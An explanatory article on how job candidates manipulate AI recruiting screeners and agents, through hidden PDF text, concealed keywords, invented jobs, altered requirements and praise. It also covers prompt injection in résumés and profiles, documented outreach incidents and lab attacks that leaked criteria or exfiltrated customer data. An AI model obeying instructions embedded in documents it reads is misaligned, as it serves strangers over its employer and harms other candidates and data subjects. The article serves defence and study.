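# Manipulation of AI recruiting agents through candidate-supplied data

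## What does an AI recruiting agent do with a candidate's profile?

An AI recruiting agent is software built on a language model that carries out recruiting steps, such as finding, screening, ranking and messaging candidates, with limited human direction. Employers get these agents from job platforms and makers of human-resources software. The agents judge candidates largely by text, most of which the candidates supply themselves in résumés, public profiles, answers to screening questions and chat replies. Some candidates try to steer the software, for example by padding a list of skills or adding a sentence addressed to the model. An employer who trusts the resulting score may interview one of them instead of a better candidate.

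The agent runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI model that reads and produces text. Its prompt is everything it receives at one time, including both the employer's instructions and the candidate's material. Recruiters had already automated much of their sorting before they adopted LLMs, and they still use the older methods alongside them.

### From keyword filters to agents

A keyword filter checks whether a profile contains certain words. Early electronic recruiting relied heavily on such filters and on manually maintained fields, according to Zhao and Wei's review of the field, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026). Anyone could inspect the requirements, but the filters missed synonyms, so a search for "payroll" would not find a candidate who wrote "wage accounting".

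Similarity matching handles differences in wording between a résumé and a job description. A model converts each document into a vector, a long list of numbers, and measures how closely the two vectors point in the same direction. The usual measure is the cosine of the angle between them, (r · j) / (|r| |j|), where r is the résumé vector and j is the job vector. Zhao and Wei date the neural versions of this method to about 2018, when models began to learn from records of past applications. These models give "wage accounting" and "payroll" similar vectors, but the employer gets a score with little explanation.

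The screener is the part of a recruiting system that scores or ranks candidates against a job description. An LLM-based screener takes a résumé and criteria written in ordinary language, and writes a judgment with reasons. This takes much more computation per candidate than comparing vectors. ConFit v3, one of the research systems that Zhao and Wei cover, does it only for the twenty candidates that a less computationally intensive search has already found.

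An agent has tools, which are functions the model can call, such as a people search, a calendar or a mail account. It usually also has memory, which is stored text or data that carries over between sessions. Zhao and Wei reserve the term "recruiting agent" for a system that keeps track of a case, observes through tools and adapts its next step to what it finds. They call it "action-capable" only if it can also change an outside system or start a consequential exchange with someone. An action-capable agent can therefore write to a candidate it has just scored, while an LLM screener only returns the score.

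### Two people and one vacancy

Suppose a hospital group needs a payroll manager, and Joan Pettit sends in her résumé. Derek Oyelaran, who runs payroll for a bus company, hasn't heard of the vacancy but has a public profile.

The recruiter describes the job, and the agent turns the description into a list of criteria. It uses only the employer's words at this stage, and a mistake harms everyone affected by the later steps. In Zhao and Wei's worked example, a fictional search for a senior retrieval engineer, the typical failure is that the agent turns a preference into a hard exclusion without telling the recruiter. TalentScout, the research agent in *An Interactive Agent for Requirement-Driven Candidate Sourcing* (2026), briefly interviews the recruiter before searching. Its designers argue that the bottleneck in finding people is defining the requirement, and that retrieval is easier.

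Derek's profile first matters at the search, when the agent queries an index of profiles and gets back a pool of limited size. Derek wrote the profile that is checked against the employer's criteria, so a few of his words help decide whether he is in the pool. If his headline reads "people operations", he may be left out, and no later step can fix this because a ranker can only order the people it receives. The agent also uses data about Derek's behaviour, which he didn't write for anyone. Hutchinson reported in *LinkedIn updates its AI-powered hiring bot* (2026) that LinkedIn's agent estimates how receptive a person might be from activity on the platform, "Open to Work" details and responsiveness to messages.

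Joan instead uploads a PDF she made to the employer's applicant tracking system (ATS), the database and workflow software that receives and handles applications. The first step is text extraction, in which a program pulls the characters out of the file as plain text and discards most of the layout. Colour and size are usually lost too, so white letters on a white page come out the same as black ones. Text that software extracts but a human reader of the page does not see is called hidden text. Derek has less opportunity to hide text because a profile form normally accepts words and ignores their formatting.

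Parsing then sorts the string into fields such as employer, job title, dates, degrees and skills. The output looks fairly official because it resembles a database record, but Joan typed every value in it. Parsing errors can also occur without any manipulation. Zhao and Wei list misread characters and rare job titles among the things that can make a qualified person unreachable.

At the scoring step, the screener receives the employer's criteria, Joan's record and often the full text of her résumé. A simple screener returns a number. Zhao and Wei set out a more careful design, which marks each criterion as supported, contradicted or unknown and cites the passage it relied on. If Joan's résumé doesn't mention her right to work in the country, the system should mark that criterion "unknown", not "contradicted". The citations help a recruiter catch claims that the model made up, but not claims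 that Joan made up, because she wrote the cited passage.

Ranking turns the scores into an ordered list, in which Derek and Joan may now appear next to each other. The software produced those scores, but it based them on what the candidates wrote. When there are hundreds of applications, a candidate's position matters more than the score, because a recruiter with limited time reads from the top. LinkedIn reports that applicants whom its agent rates as top matches are 2.6 times as likely to get an interview as those it rates lower. The agent may be picking the people whom recruiters would have chosen anyway, or recruiters may be following its ratings.

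The agent then contacts the candidates. It uses Derek's profile and the job description to write him a message that mentions his years at the bus company. It sends Joan screening questions, perhaps in a chat, and her answers are new candidate-supplied text that enters the system while it is running. The agent then produces a summary for the recruiter or a calendar entry. Some systems also conduct the first interview. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) lists workplace agents, including one that interviews candidates by voice or video on demand and another that schedules interviews.

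### Instructions and documents in one stream

When the screener reads Joan's résumé, the LLM receives a single sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts what text should follow. The sequence might contain the employer's instructions, then the job description, then the résumé. Developers put headings or special markers between the parts and train models to give the employer's part more weight. Both measures help, but the markers are tokens in the same sequence, and the weighting is a learned tendency. An LLM therefore doesn't separate instructions from data as firmly as a database program, which can treat a customer's name strictly as a value and never run it as a command.

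Prompt injection exploits this. It is text placed in a model's input to make the model do something other than its assigned task, and it is indirect when it arrives in a document the model was asked to read. An instruction hidden in Joan's résumé would be indirect, because she never types into the employer's system and the employer's software passes her résumé to the model. Derek would not need to apply, because a sentence in his public profile could reach the agent of any employer searching for payroll managers.

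Much manipulation contains no instructions to the model. If a candidate claims a certificate she does not hold, the model does its assigned task properly, but on false evidence. With or without such instructions, the central difficulty is that candidates supply the evidence used to judge them and have an interest in the result. Applicants have always had that interest, and experienced recruiters discount their claims accordingly. An employer cannot solve the problem by excluding candidate text, because little would be left to judge.

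An employer can, however, look for evidence that the candidate did not write. LinkedIn says that 64% of talent acquisition professionals in the United States find it harder than before to know whom to trust and what is real when they assess candidates. Its newest agent therefore shows whether a candidate is verified, and members can connect outside apps to their profiles to demonstrate their skills. LinkedIn sells these features, so its survey calls for some caution, but the features do address the weakness of relying on candidates' own claims. Researchers have studied this problem less than one might expect. None of the 40 works that Zhao and Wei coded, which are only a selection of the research, tested usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together.

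### What employers are using at the end of 2026

LinkedIn first deployed its Hiring Assistant on October 29, 2024, according to the AI Agent Index's *LinkedIn Talent Agents* entry. LinkedIn says more than 20,000 companies now use its hiring agents. On September 30, 2026, Hutchinson described a second version as already available, but LinkedIn's announcement, dated a day later, says existing customers who use the product in English will receive it automatically from November. The main change is in the agent's memory. In LinkedIn's example, a recruiter asks for a product manager, and the agent looks for one near the office with mid-level experience in retail because the recruiter has hired people like that before. The new version also gathers data from applicant tracking systems and answers to prescreening questions in one place. LeadDev reported that connectors to outside tracking systems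 already let the agent review résumés as well as LinkedIn profiles, so it can review a file like Joan's.

LinkedIn's engineers described the design in October 2025, and ZenML's *Building an Enterprise-Grade AI Agent for Recruiting at Scale* (2025) summarizes their account. Each recruiter has a separate instance of the agent. A supervising component breaks a request into steps and passes them to specialized parts, which search, evaluate, write messages and so on. Once the recruiter and the agent have settled the requirements, much of the work goes on in the background, a mode that LinkedIn calls "source while you sleep". A second summary of the same account, ByteByteGo's *How LinkedIn Built an AI-Powered Hiring Assistant*, has more on approvals. Together they give this division of labour:

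| Step | What the agent does by itself | What the recruiter does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Setting criteria | Drafts qualifications and infers missing details | Reviews and approves them before any evaluation |
| Search | Runs and refines queries, refreshes the pool of candidates | Nothing further once the criteria stand |
| Evaluation | Assesses profiles, résumés and new applications as they arrive | Reviews the recommendation, decides who advances |
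| Outreach | Writes and sends first messages and follow-ups | Decides whom to contact, according to ByteByteGo |
| Replies and scheduling | Answers questions from a prepared list, books phone screens | Can take over the screening |
| Learning | Infers preferences from the recruiter's clicks and messages | Approves changes to the qualifications |

The outreach row is doubtful because the sources describe the recruiter's role differently. ZenML says the agent generates and sends messages, and doesn't mention a recruiter approving each one. ByteByteGo also says the agent sends them, but that the recruiter chooses whom to contact. Both can be true if the recruiter picks candidates from a list and the agent does the rest. A LinkedIn executive told Computer Weekly, "We are not making the Hiring Assistant make autonomous choices." That seems fair in the sense that a person chooses from the shortlist.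 But LinkedIn also advertises that recruiters find qualified matches while reviewing 83% fewer profiles. If one candidate's manipulated résumé pushes another candidate below the point where the recruiter stops reading, the second candidate is passed over without any person deciding to do so.

Other products divide the work between agent and user differently. LinkedIn's Hiring Pro drafts up to five messages to candidates per job and leaves the user to review and edit each one before it goes out, Social Media Today reported. A LinkedIn agent for small businesses conducts AI screening interviews, according to ZenML (2026). The job site Indeed (2026) launched its Sourcing Assistant on June 16, 2026. It works on up to three jobs at once, searches for suitable people around the clock, writes to them and delivers their completed applications into the employer's workflow. Indeed offers messages based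 on a candidate's résumé and lets employers limit the automated outreach. It promises "full oversight" of the pipeline on its product page, which doesn't mention approval of individual messages.

Zhao and Wei's scale makes such products easier to compare. Its levels are P0 (the system may only observe), P1 (recommend), P2 (prepare an action for approval) and P3 (carry out the action). Hiring Pro's messages are at P2. Hiring Assistant's replies and scheduling look like P3, and so does Sourcing Assistant's outreach, unless Indeed has an approval step that it does not advertise. Zhao and Wei deliberately left out the power to hire or reject, which a person can keep while the software does everything else. None of the work they coded showed that a system could safely hold that power alone.

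### From invisible keywords to hidden orders

Long before AI recruiting agents existed, some applicants pasted the job advertisement's terms into their résumés in white or tiny type, so that keyword filters would find them and recruiters would not. Those filters could only count the hidden words, but an LLM may act on them. The programmer Simon Willison coined the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, and demonstrations using the kinds of material candidates supply followed within months. In March 2023 the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan put a line of white text on his own web page asking Microsoft's Bing chatbot to include the word "cow" in its answer about him, and it did. That same year the security researcher Kai Greshake, who had just co-written an early paper on indirect prompt injection, released a tool that added similar invisible text to a PDF résumé. Job seekers have since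 shared such lines on social media, and recruiters have found them in real applications.

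## How can words in a résumé change the score?

To find out whether a line added to a résumé worked, researchers compare the screener's verdict with and without it. Mu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *AI Security Beyond Core Domains*, write the screener as a function f, which takes a job description J and a résumé R and returns one of three levels:

f(J, R) → no match (0), potential match (1) or strong match (2)

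The candidate changes R into R′ and leaves J alone. The attack succeeds if

level(f(J, R′)) > level(f(J, R))

Suppose the hospital group's screener rates Joan Pettit's honest résumé a potential match for the payroll job. If she adds a hidden sentence and the same screener then rates her a strong match, the sentence worked. If the screener had rated her a strong match from the start, nothing she added could count as a success, because that is the highest rating.

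This definition compares the screener's ratings only with each other and leaves open whether Joan deserves the higher level. Mu and colleagues used it because they had no dependable right answer to measure against. They asked three people with experience of hiring for software jobs to label 61 pairs of job and candidate, and all three chose the same level for only 20 of them. The drawback is that the definition also counts cases where the screener underrated a well-qualified candidate, who then reached the correct level by cheating. It may also count some increases that are due to chance. Mu and colleagues ran the models at their default settings, which usually allow some randomness, so a model can rate an unchanged résumé higher on a second run.

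Other screeners rank candidates, so when one moves up, at least one other moves down. *Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave a model ten résumés at a time and measured rank gain, the candidate's place before the change minus the place after it. A move from seventh to third is a gain of four, and any gain above zero counts as a success. This measure detects changes too small to move a candidate between three levels. But it counts a move from tenth to ninth and a move from sixth to fifth as equal successes, even though the first will rarely lead to an interview and the second will if the recruiter interviews the top five.

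### What candidates add

Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Real-World Prompt Injection Attacks in LLM-based Resume Screening*, studied hidden text in real résumés from the recruiting-software company hireEZ and sorted it by whether it contains a command. In instruction injection, the candidate writes a command telling the screener what to decide. In data injection, the candidate hides qualifications, keywords or job requirements, without giving a command, to try to raise the score. Mu and colleagues tested instructions and three kinds of data injection, and Baxi and colleagues added plain praise, which fits neither category well.

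**Instructions.** David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, gives the example of a recruiter's system that tells an LLM to score each CV against the requirements. One CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The model may comply, because it learned in training that a request tends to be followed by an answer that complies with it, whoever wrote the request. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes markers and warning labels around the résumé as useful engineering, but not a hard security boundary.

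David C compares the model to a "confused deputy", a security term for a program that can be made to use its powers for someone who lacks them. Joan can't put herself on the interview list, but the screener can recommend her for it, and a successful instruction in her résumé makes it do so.

Zhang and colleagues found several forms of instruction in real résumés. The simplest demands a good result. Another tells the model to disregard the employer's instructions, which removes the competing instruction. A rarer form is written as though the candidate had already passed the screening, so that the model may continue from there. Most of the instructions combined more than one technique. Researchers have also used automated search to find strings that steer a particular model, and these often look like gibberish to a person. Zhang and colleagues found no such strings in the résumés, probably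 because few applicants have the skill to make them.

An instruction can also target competitors. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) gives the example of a résumé containing an instruction to ignore everyone who worked for a certain company. This works only if the system puts several résumés into one prompt. It could move the applicant up a ranking without changing the applicant's own level, in which case Mu and colleagues' definition would not cover it.

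**Concealed keywords.** The candidate copies terms from the job advertisement into the résumé where a person won't see them. A keyword filter counts each one as a match, and in similarity matching they move the résumé's vector closer to the job's. They are weaker evidence for an LLM, because a bare list doesn't show where Joan used a payroll package or for how long. Mu and colleagues repeated the terms to give them more weight, but concealed keywords were still the least effective type of manipulation on most of the models they tested.

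A candidate can also conceal an invented job in the résumé, with an employer, a title, dates and duties all built around the advertisement's terms. These details supply the context that a list of keywords lacks, and the model can't tell the invented job from Joan's real ones by looking at the document. On every model in Mu and colleagues' tests, invented experience raised candidates' levels more often than keywords did.

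**Concealed changes to the job requirements.** This type lowers the requirements Joan is scored against and leaves her qualifications as they are. The hidden text might state that the employer no longer requires experience. In Mu and colleagues' setup, the job requirements and the candidate's profile stand one after the other in the same prompt, under separate headings, so a passage in the profile can pass for an update to the requirements. In the notation above, f(J, R′) equals f(J*, R), where J* is an easier job than J. Some applicants in Zhang and colleagues' data copied the advertised requirements into their résumés word for word. This sounds similar, but like keywords, it makes the résumé resemble J and doesn't change J itself.

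In Mu and colleagues' tests, changing the requirements was usually the most effective type of manipulation. But the text they used for it announced lower requirements and also included an instruction to rate applicants a strong match whatever their background. Their invented experience also came with a label declaring a perfect match. These additions make the comparison between types rough, and it can't show how effective changing the requirements would be without the instruction.

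**Plain praise.** Baxi and colleagues added one sentence calling the candidate exceptionally well qualified. The sentence doesn't instruct the model or claim any skill, degree or year of experience. In some tests, all ten candidates had the same amount of experience, so the model had little else on which to base a strict ranking. The third-person wording may also have helped, because it reads like someone else's assessment and the model can't tell from raw text who wrote it. The effect varied considerably by model. With equal candidates, praise helped about as much as a direct command in DeepSeek-V3.2, while in GPT-4o-mini the command worked and praise had little effect. The advantage also shrank as more of the ten candidates used the same sentence, because it no longer set them apart from each other.

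### Present for the software, absent for the eye

A PDF stores characters along with instructions for drawing them, such as font, size, colour and position. A viewer follows these instructions to display the page, while text extraction mostly ignores them. Anything that keeps characters from showing on the page but leaves them in the file therefore produces hidden text. Murray (2025) lists many ways to do this in *PhantomLint* and argues that, because there are so many, a detector should not depend on knowing which one a candidate used.

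The most common way to hide text in a résumé is to match its colour to the background or make it fully transparent. Very small type can look like a speck or a thin line. Text can also lie outside the visible page or underneath an image. Some formats have layers that the author can switch off, which keeps their contents in the file but off the page. Metadata, which is information stored with a document but not displayed as part of it, can also hold text that a person reading the page won't see.

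Other methods manipulate the characters themselves. A font can pair a character code with the wrong shape, so that a person sees one word and the software extracts another. A candidate can also insert invisible, zero-width characters between ordinary letters, or replace Latin letters with look-alikes from other alphabets. Look-alikes make it harder for a filter to recognize the words, but the recruiter can still see the sentence.

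Two programs may extract different text from the same PDF. Murray found that a common extraction tool skipped text on a switched-off layer but that ChatGPT still received it. The same PDF could therefore steer one employer's screener but not another's. This weakness is older than LLM screening. *CrackedPDFs* (Thienpreecha and Subramanian, 2026) cites earlier security research in which people and online services got different content from a single PDF.

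Thienpreecha and Subramanian are more concerned with the information lost when a program extracts a résumé's text. Hidden text is often suspicious because of how it reached the model, not because of what it means, and the program discards the coordinates, colours and layers that would show this. A screener that receives only the plain text therefore has no grounds for treating hidden words differently from visible ones. A system that works from images of the pages receives roughly what a person sees, so most hidden text never reaches it.

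Mu and colleagues inserted web-style markup into text profiles without rendering them as pages, so the model received the hiding codes along with the words. Those codes gave it a clue that something was concealed, which a model reading text from a PDF would normally lack. The results help show how models respond to the words, but they can't show which methods of hiding survive an employer's extraction software.

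### One résumé in two systems

Suppose the hospital group lists eight skills for the payroll job, and Joan's honest résumé shows five of them. Here are two simple systems the group might use.

The skill counter parses her résumé into fields and counts how many skills in the skills field are on the employer's list. It rates up to three as "no match", four to six as a "potential match", and seven or eight as a "strong match". The prompt screener pastes the whole extracted text below the job description and asks an LLM to choose one of the same three ratings. Suppose both rate the honest résumé a "potential match".

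Joan now hides the three missing skills in her skills section. The parser adds them to the skills field, and the counter finds all eight and returns a strong match. The prompt screener's model also receives a résumé with all eight skills. It may not change its verdict unless the résumé also shows her using them in a job, but it has more evidence in her favour. The hidden skills can help her in both systems because both judge candidates by their skills.

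If she hides a command instead, the parser finds no skill, date or degree in it. It drops the sentence or leaves it in a field the counter doesn't use, so the count is still five. In the prompt screener, the command enters the same sequence of tokens as the employer's request, and the model may follow it.

| What Joan conceals | Skill counter | Prompt screener |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The three missing skills | Counts eight and returns a strong match | May return a strong match on the added evidence |
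| An invented job that uses those skills | Rises if the parser collects skills from job entries | May return a strong match, with dates and duties in support |
| A command to approve her | Still counts five | May obey |
| A note that lowers the requirements | Still counts five, because the employer's list is stored elsewhere | May judge her against the easier job |
| A sentence of praise | Still counts five | May tip a close decision |

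In a real system, a crude counter that searches the whole résumé might award a point for a note saying that pension administration is *not* required, because the note contains the words "pension administration". The note would raise the score in a way Joan didn't intend.

Many parsers are now LLMs too, so a command in a résumé can also target them. *Design Patterns* considers a system in which one model reduces each résumé to fixed fields, such as years of experience, before the system compares candidates. A field that holds only a number can't pass the command on to the next step, but the command can still trick the model into entering a larger number. The later steps then receive a false qualification in an official-looking field.

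A third arrangement, also in *Design Patterns*, uses similarity matching to choose the best few résumés and then has an LLM summarize them. A command alone does little for Joan at the matching step. If she also fits her wording to the public job advertisement, her résumé can get into the top few, and the LLM then reads the command. The two kinds of injection can work together, so an employer can't rely on an older kind of filter to protect the model behind it.

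Over 90% of the injected résumés that Zhang and colleagues found contained data and no explicit instruction. They suggest this is because screening systems often parse résumés into fields and apply keyword rules first, which drops a bare command but keeps a hidden skill. This explanation fits the skill counter well, but it remains a hypothesis, since they had no hiring decisions to compare and chose not to try attacks on working systems. Applicants rarely know how an employer's software works, and they may hide keywords as much out of habit as calculation. The data contain hidden keywords from as early as 2019, before LLM screening was common.

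### When does candidate text become an instruction?

The independent researcher Barach (2026), in *ResumeShield*, gives a condition that separates commands from false evidence. He divides the prompt into a region I, which holds the employer's instructions, and a region D, which holds what the candidate supplied. An injection then requires that

∃ t ⊆ candidate text such that t ⊆ I

For a command in a résumé to work, text the candidate wrote must end up in the instruction region. This happens automatically if the prompt screener places Joan's résumé straight after the employer's instructions without marking where the résumé begins. White type, metadata and similar methods are then ways of getting the text there unseen. The skill counter has no instruction region, so a command doesn't work on it.

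It is hard to decide where I ends. An employer can mark the boundary, but the model may not follow the markers, and Barach accepts that a model without special training will follow them only partly. It therefore makes more sense to define I as whatever the model treats as instructions, wherever the employer's software placed it. Under that definition, a command inside a carefully marked résumé still meets the condition if the model follows it.

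Now let t be a false statement that Joan holds a payroll certificate. The statement is in D, where it belongs, and the model treats it as evidence, not as an instruction, so Barach's condition is not met. The level may still rise, and if it does, the attack succeeds by Mu and colleagues' definition. Even with a perfect barrier between I and D, the false claim would count in full, because the barrier is meant to make the model treat candidate text as evidence.

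Conversely, a model can meet Barach's condition, by taking instructions from a candidate, without raising that candidate's level. Murray found a CV with hidden text asking for a story about two cartoon characters. A model could write that story and leave the candidate's level unchanged.

Job requirements hidden in a résumé are harder to classify. They count as data injection if no instruction accompanies them, but they work only if the model mistakes the candidate's words for the employer's. They therefore fall under Barach's condition, and a system that kept the two sources separate should stop them. Praise mostly falls outside the condition, because a model that gives a flattering sentence too much weight is still treating it as evidence.

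### Hidden text, exaggeration and lies

A candidate can hide text in a résumé without lying. If Joan has the three missing skills and adds them in white type, every word is true, but she has given the software material that the recruiter doesn't know about. Zhang and colleagues' reviewers checked whether the text was in the file, whether a person would struggle to see it and whether it looked like an intentional attempt to manipulate the screening. They did not check whether the hidden skills were real, so some of the résumés they counted may have belonged to honest people who used poor judgment.

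The question about intent is necessary because some hidden text is innocent. The false alarms that Zhang and colleagues found included decorative lettering in the background colour, fragments of watermarks left by file converters, and oddly formatted headers. A candidate who used a template may not know such text is there.

Barach's study excludes visible false claims because he treats them as a problem of truthfulness, to be solved by checking. A recruiter who sees a payroll certificate listed on a résumé, for example, can ask for a copy. This gives a liar a reason to hide the claim, since an invented job in white type can raise the score without coming up in an interview based on the printed résumé. This fails if the agent's summary mentions a job that the recruiter can't find on the page.

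There is no sharp line between exaggeration and an attack. Joan might write that she "led" a change of payroll system when she was one of four people working on it, and recruiters expect some of this. If she put Baxi and colleagues' sentence of praise in her opening paragraph, in ordinary black type, few people would call it an attack. An experienced recruiter would skip it, but some models would rank her higher. A résumé that an AI tool has only polished may also benefit from the screener's preferences, even though nothing in it is hidden or false.

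## What changes when the system can write to candidates and use tools?

A hidden command can make a screening system give a wrong score, but the score has no effect until a recruiter or another program uses it. An agent can do more because its output also operates tools. The model writes a line that names a tool, such as "send email", and supplies the details, such as a recipient and a message, and ordinary software carries it out. That software can check that the address is valid, but it usually can't determine whether the model wrote the line because of the employer's instructions or because of a sentence in a candidate's profile.

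Candidate text can change the content of an action the employer wanted, or it can trigger an action the employer never wanted. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* illustrates the difference with an assistant that emails the day's schedule to someone's boss. If the software fixes the steps and the recipient before the model reads the calendar, a malicious calendar entry can't add another step, but it can still change what the email says. In recruiting, there are real cases of altered messages, while the evidence for unwanted actions comes from laboratories.

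### Profile text in the outreach message

Cameron Mattis, an executive at the payments company Stripe, added a line to his LinkedIn profile asking any LLM that read it to include a flan recipe in its message to him. He then received a recruiter's email containing one, and posted screenshots on LinkedIn and X. The Daily Dot's *Can't believe this actually works* (2025) quotes his comments under the LinkedIn post. Asked if it was satire, he said it wasn't and that "the recruiter admitted as much". He thought the recruiter had probably found his email address somewhere other than LinkedIn.

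The recruiter's system needed only a public profile and a model to draft messages. If the screenshots are genuine, a model received Mattis's profile in its prompt and followed an instruction in the profile, and nobody removed the recipe before the email went out.

The message came by email from a domain that Midwest Frontier AI's *Hiring With AI?* traced to a company that uses AI for headhunting, so it doesn't show a fault in LinkedIn's own agent. *Hiring With AI?* also infers that an agent probably sent the email without a person's involvement, because the domain name contains "MCP", a standard for connecting models to tools. That evidence is weak, since a recruiter who approves messages without reading them would send the same email.

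The recipe also doesn't show how the recruiter chose Mattis. The company could have found him with a keyword search and used an LLM only to write the email, although Business Standard (2025) described the recipe as something he would receive if he was shortlisted, and the Daily Dot concluded that LLMs were screening profiles. No one knows how many other systems read the same profile and sent an ordinary message, so the case can't give a success rate.

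A similar case followed in May 2026. A software developer who uses the name tmuxvim added instructions to his LinkedIn profile telling any AI that read it to call him "My Lord" and write in the English of about the year 900. According to Tom's Hardware's *LinkedIn user hides AI prompt injection in bio to force recruitment spam*, he got a recruiter's message that opened "My Lord Arthur" and went on in something like Old English about a hoard of gold, apparently the client's funding. The evidence is again the user's own screenshots. It is a little stronger as evidence that nobody reviewed the message before it was sent, because a recruiter might skim past a recipe at the bottom of an email but would probably notice a whole message in a language almost nobody reads.

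This is the clearest of the few documented incidents involving recruiting agents in 2026. No public report from that year appears to describe a candidate's text making such an agent send out files, reveal another person's data or change someone else's record.

Both men meant it as a joke, and the recruiters were only embarrassed. Midwest Frontier AI worries that a candidate could use a profile to request an immediate job offer or a salary far above the range, and asks whether the employer would be bound by what the agent wrote. This would require an agent that is free to discuss terms. It remains hypothetical in recruiting, but companies have tried to take back promises made by their customer-service chatbots.

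### Documents that set off actions

Kutal (2025) built a test system called AI Recruiter, which extracts text from PDF résumés, finds the closest matches to a job and has the model GPT-4o score them. Hidden text moved a résumé up the ranking but could have no other effect, because the system could only read, match and score résumés.

Kutal then listed actions that a résumé might trigger if the model had more tools, but tested none of them. The model might open links in the résumé, run code from a candidate's online projects or forward its summary straight to the human-resources department. Forwarding the summary creates a phishing risk, because a recruiter who would ignore a link in a stranger's email may click on one in a report from the employer's own software.

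*Narrative Privilege Escalation*, an undated security report, describes an attack on a small open-source agent that takes job applications from an inbox, extracts each CV into a record, compares the record with the employer's job offers and emails a reply. An LLM does each of the last three steps, and the output of each step goes into the prompt for the next. According to the report, text in a single CV replaced the applicant's record with one for a celebrity, produced a perfect match score and filled the reply with a cooking recipe, a summary of the Second World War and some computer code.

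The agent also checked applicants by searching the web for the details in their CVs. The celebrity's name returned many results, so the agent marked the application as verified without confirming that the celebrity had submitted it.

This is a laboratory demonstration, and the target looks like a course project with few protections at the start, so it can't show how easily a commercial product would fail. It does show that splitting the work among several models gives no protection if each one accepts the previous model's output without checking it. The attack also needed no unusual permissions, since an agent that answers applications must be able to read attachments, store records and send email.

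### Exposure of criteria and other candidates' data

The agent's reply goes to the person who supplied the text, so it can also disclose information to them. In the same tests, the agent's email reproduced the full internal job offer, including discriminatory criteria that candidates were never supposed to see. The offer was in the matching model's prompt because the model needs the requirements to compare them with a CV. The developers then began checking CVs for commands, but nobody had thought to check the application email. The testers got the offer again by including a polite request there, similar to one an honest applicant might make.

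To reveal other candidates' data, an agent needs wider access, such as a database search or several people's files in one prompt. The closest example in a commercial product comes from sales software, where the security company Noma found a flaw it named ForcedLeak in Salesforce's Agentforce agents. The Hacker News' *Salesforce Patches Critical ForcedLeak* (2025) describes an attack in which a stranger puts instructions in the description field of a public web form for sales enquiries. The form's contents go into the customer database. When an employee later asks the agent to deal with the enquiry, the agent also follows the stranger's instructions, looking up other customers' details and sending them to an outside web address.

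The address was on Salesforce's list of approved sites, but its registration had lapsed and anyone could buy it for about $5. Infosecurity Magazine's *Critical Vulnerability in Salesforce AgentForce Exposed* gives the flaw a severity score of 9.4 and reports that Salesforce took back the domain and restricted the addresses its agents could send data to. Those changes blocked the route by which data could leave, but a model could still follow a stranger's instructions. Noma's work was a demonstration, not a known theft. It matters for recruiting because a job application also contains free text from a stranger that an employee's software later reads.

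Simon Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for the combination of access to private data, exposure to untrusted text and a way to send data out. He argues that the only reliable protection is to remove one of the three, and that the ability to send data out is generally the easiest to remove. Removing it is awkward in recruiting, because employers buy the agent partly to write to people. An employer could instead limit what the message-writing part can read, for example to Derek's profile and the public job advertisement.

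Candidates' data can also leak without anyone manipulating an agent. In October 2026, O’Malior reported in *133 Job Postings, 102 Candidates, and One Big AI Blind Spot* that a recruiting firm using AI had exposed 102 candidates' names on the open web, along with confidential client notes and "do not contact" lists. A recruiting agent with broad access might be able to read similar files.

### Text that stays in memory

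In ForcedLeak, the instructions stayed in the database until an employee asked about that enquiry. The same could happen with Joan Pettit's résumé. If the hospital group keeps it after filling the payroll job, its agent may find it a year later while searching for a finance director. By then the agent may have new tools, and a sentence that could only have changed her score when she applied might now affect an email. This can happen only if the agent searches old applications and reads their original text.

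The agent's memory of the employer's preferences is a separate risk. If something Joan wrote got into the agent's notes on what the hospital group wants, it could affect searches in which she isn't a candidate. The agent would need permission to write to that memory while reading her material. LinkedIn's Hiring Assistant gives candidates fewer ways to manipulate it, because the recruiter has to approve changes to the qualifications.

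A candidate might still influence the agent without giving it a command. If skills hidden in Joan's application put her near the top of the ranking and the recruiter then accepts her, the agent may conclude that the employer likes people with those skills and look for more of them. All of this is still only a possibility for recruiting agents, although ForcedLeak demonstrates the delay between submitting hidden text and its taking effect in a similar system.

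### Answers in an automated interview

An AI interviewer usually turns speech into text, which an LLM then reads to choose the next question or judge the answer. A spoken sentence can therefore enter the prompt just as a typed one does. In principle, a candidate could tell the interviewer what score to give, without any access to the system beyond the interview itself. Such an instruction would be harder to hide than one in a PDF because it remains in the recording, but a recruiter who sees only the score won't hear it.

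An AI interviewer with access to more data could reveal more to a candidate. *Design Patterns* describes a booking assistant whose user reserves a table and then asks whether a friend has any bookings that week. If the assistant can read everyone's calendar, it may answer. Similarly, a recruiting agent that uses the hiring manager's full calendar to arrange Joan's phone screen could tell her who else has an interview. It couldn't reveal those names if it received only a list of free times.

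There is no documented case of a candidate commanding an AI interviewer in this way, but candidates do adapt their answers to the software. In *Expecting Too Much, Getting Too Little* (2026), nine interview participants and 41 Reddit users described deliberately using certain keywords. One wrote, "It's less about being honest and more about hitting the right phrases." Some had an LLM write their answers, and some used an AI voice to deliver them. These tactics are closer to polishing a résumé than to prompt injection, though an employer can judge very little about a candidate who answers through an AI voice.

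### How permissions change the harm

Suppose Joan hides a request in her résumé for the other applicants' names and scores, and the model follows it. The result depends on what the hospital group lets the agent do.

| What the agent may do | What the sentence could cause | Can the employer undo it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Read one résumé and summarize it | An odd or invented passage, because the agent has no one else's data | Yes, by discarding the summary |
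| Read and rank all applicants together | Names and scores in the recruiter's summary of Joan | Yes, because the data stay inside the organization |
| Rank applicants and also write to them | Names and scores in an email to Joan | No |
| Change records as well | The same email, and perhaps the data copied into Joan's file, where other software may pass them on | The file perhaps, if the system keeps earlier versions, but not the email |

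The model is equally easy to fool in every row, so an employer who adds tools to a screener may see no change in its test results even though each failure does more harm. A recruiter can rerun a wrong ranking but can't recall an email. Wrong rankings can still do serious harm, because the people Joan displaces may never learn why they heard nothing.

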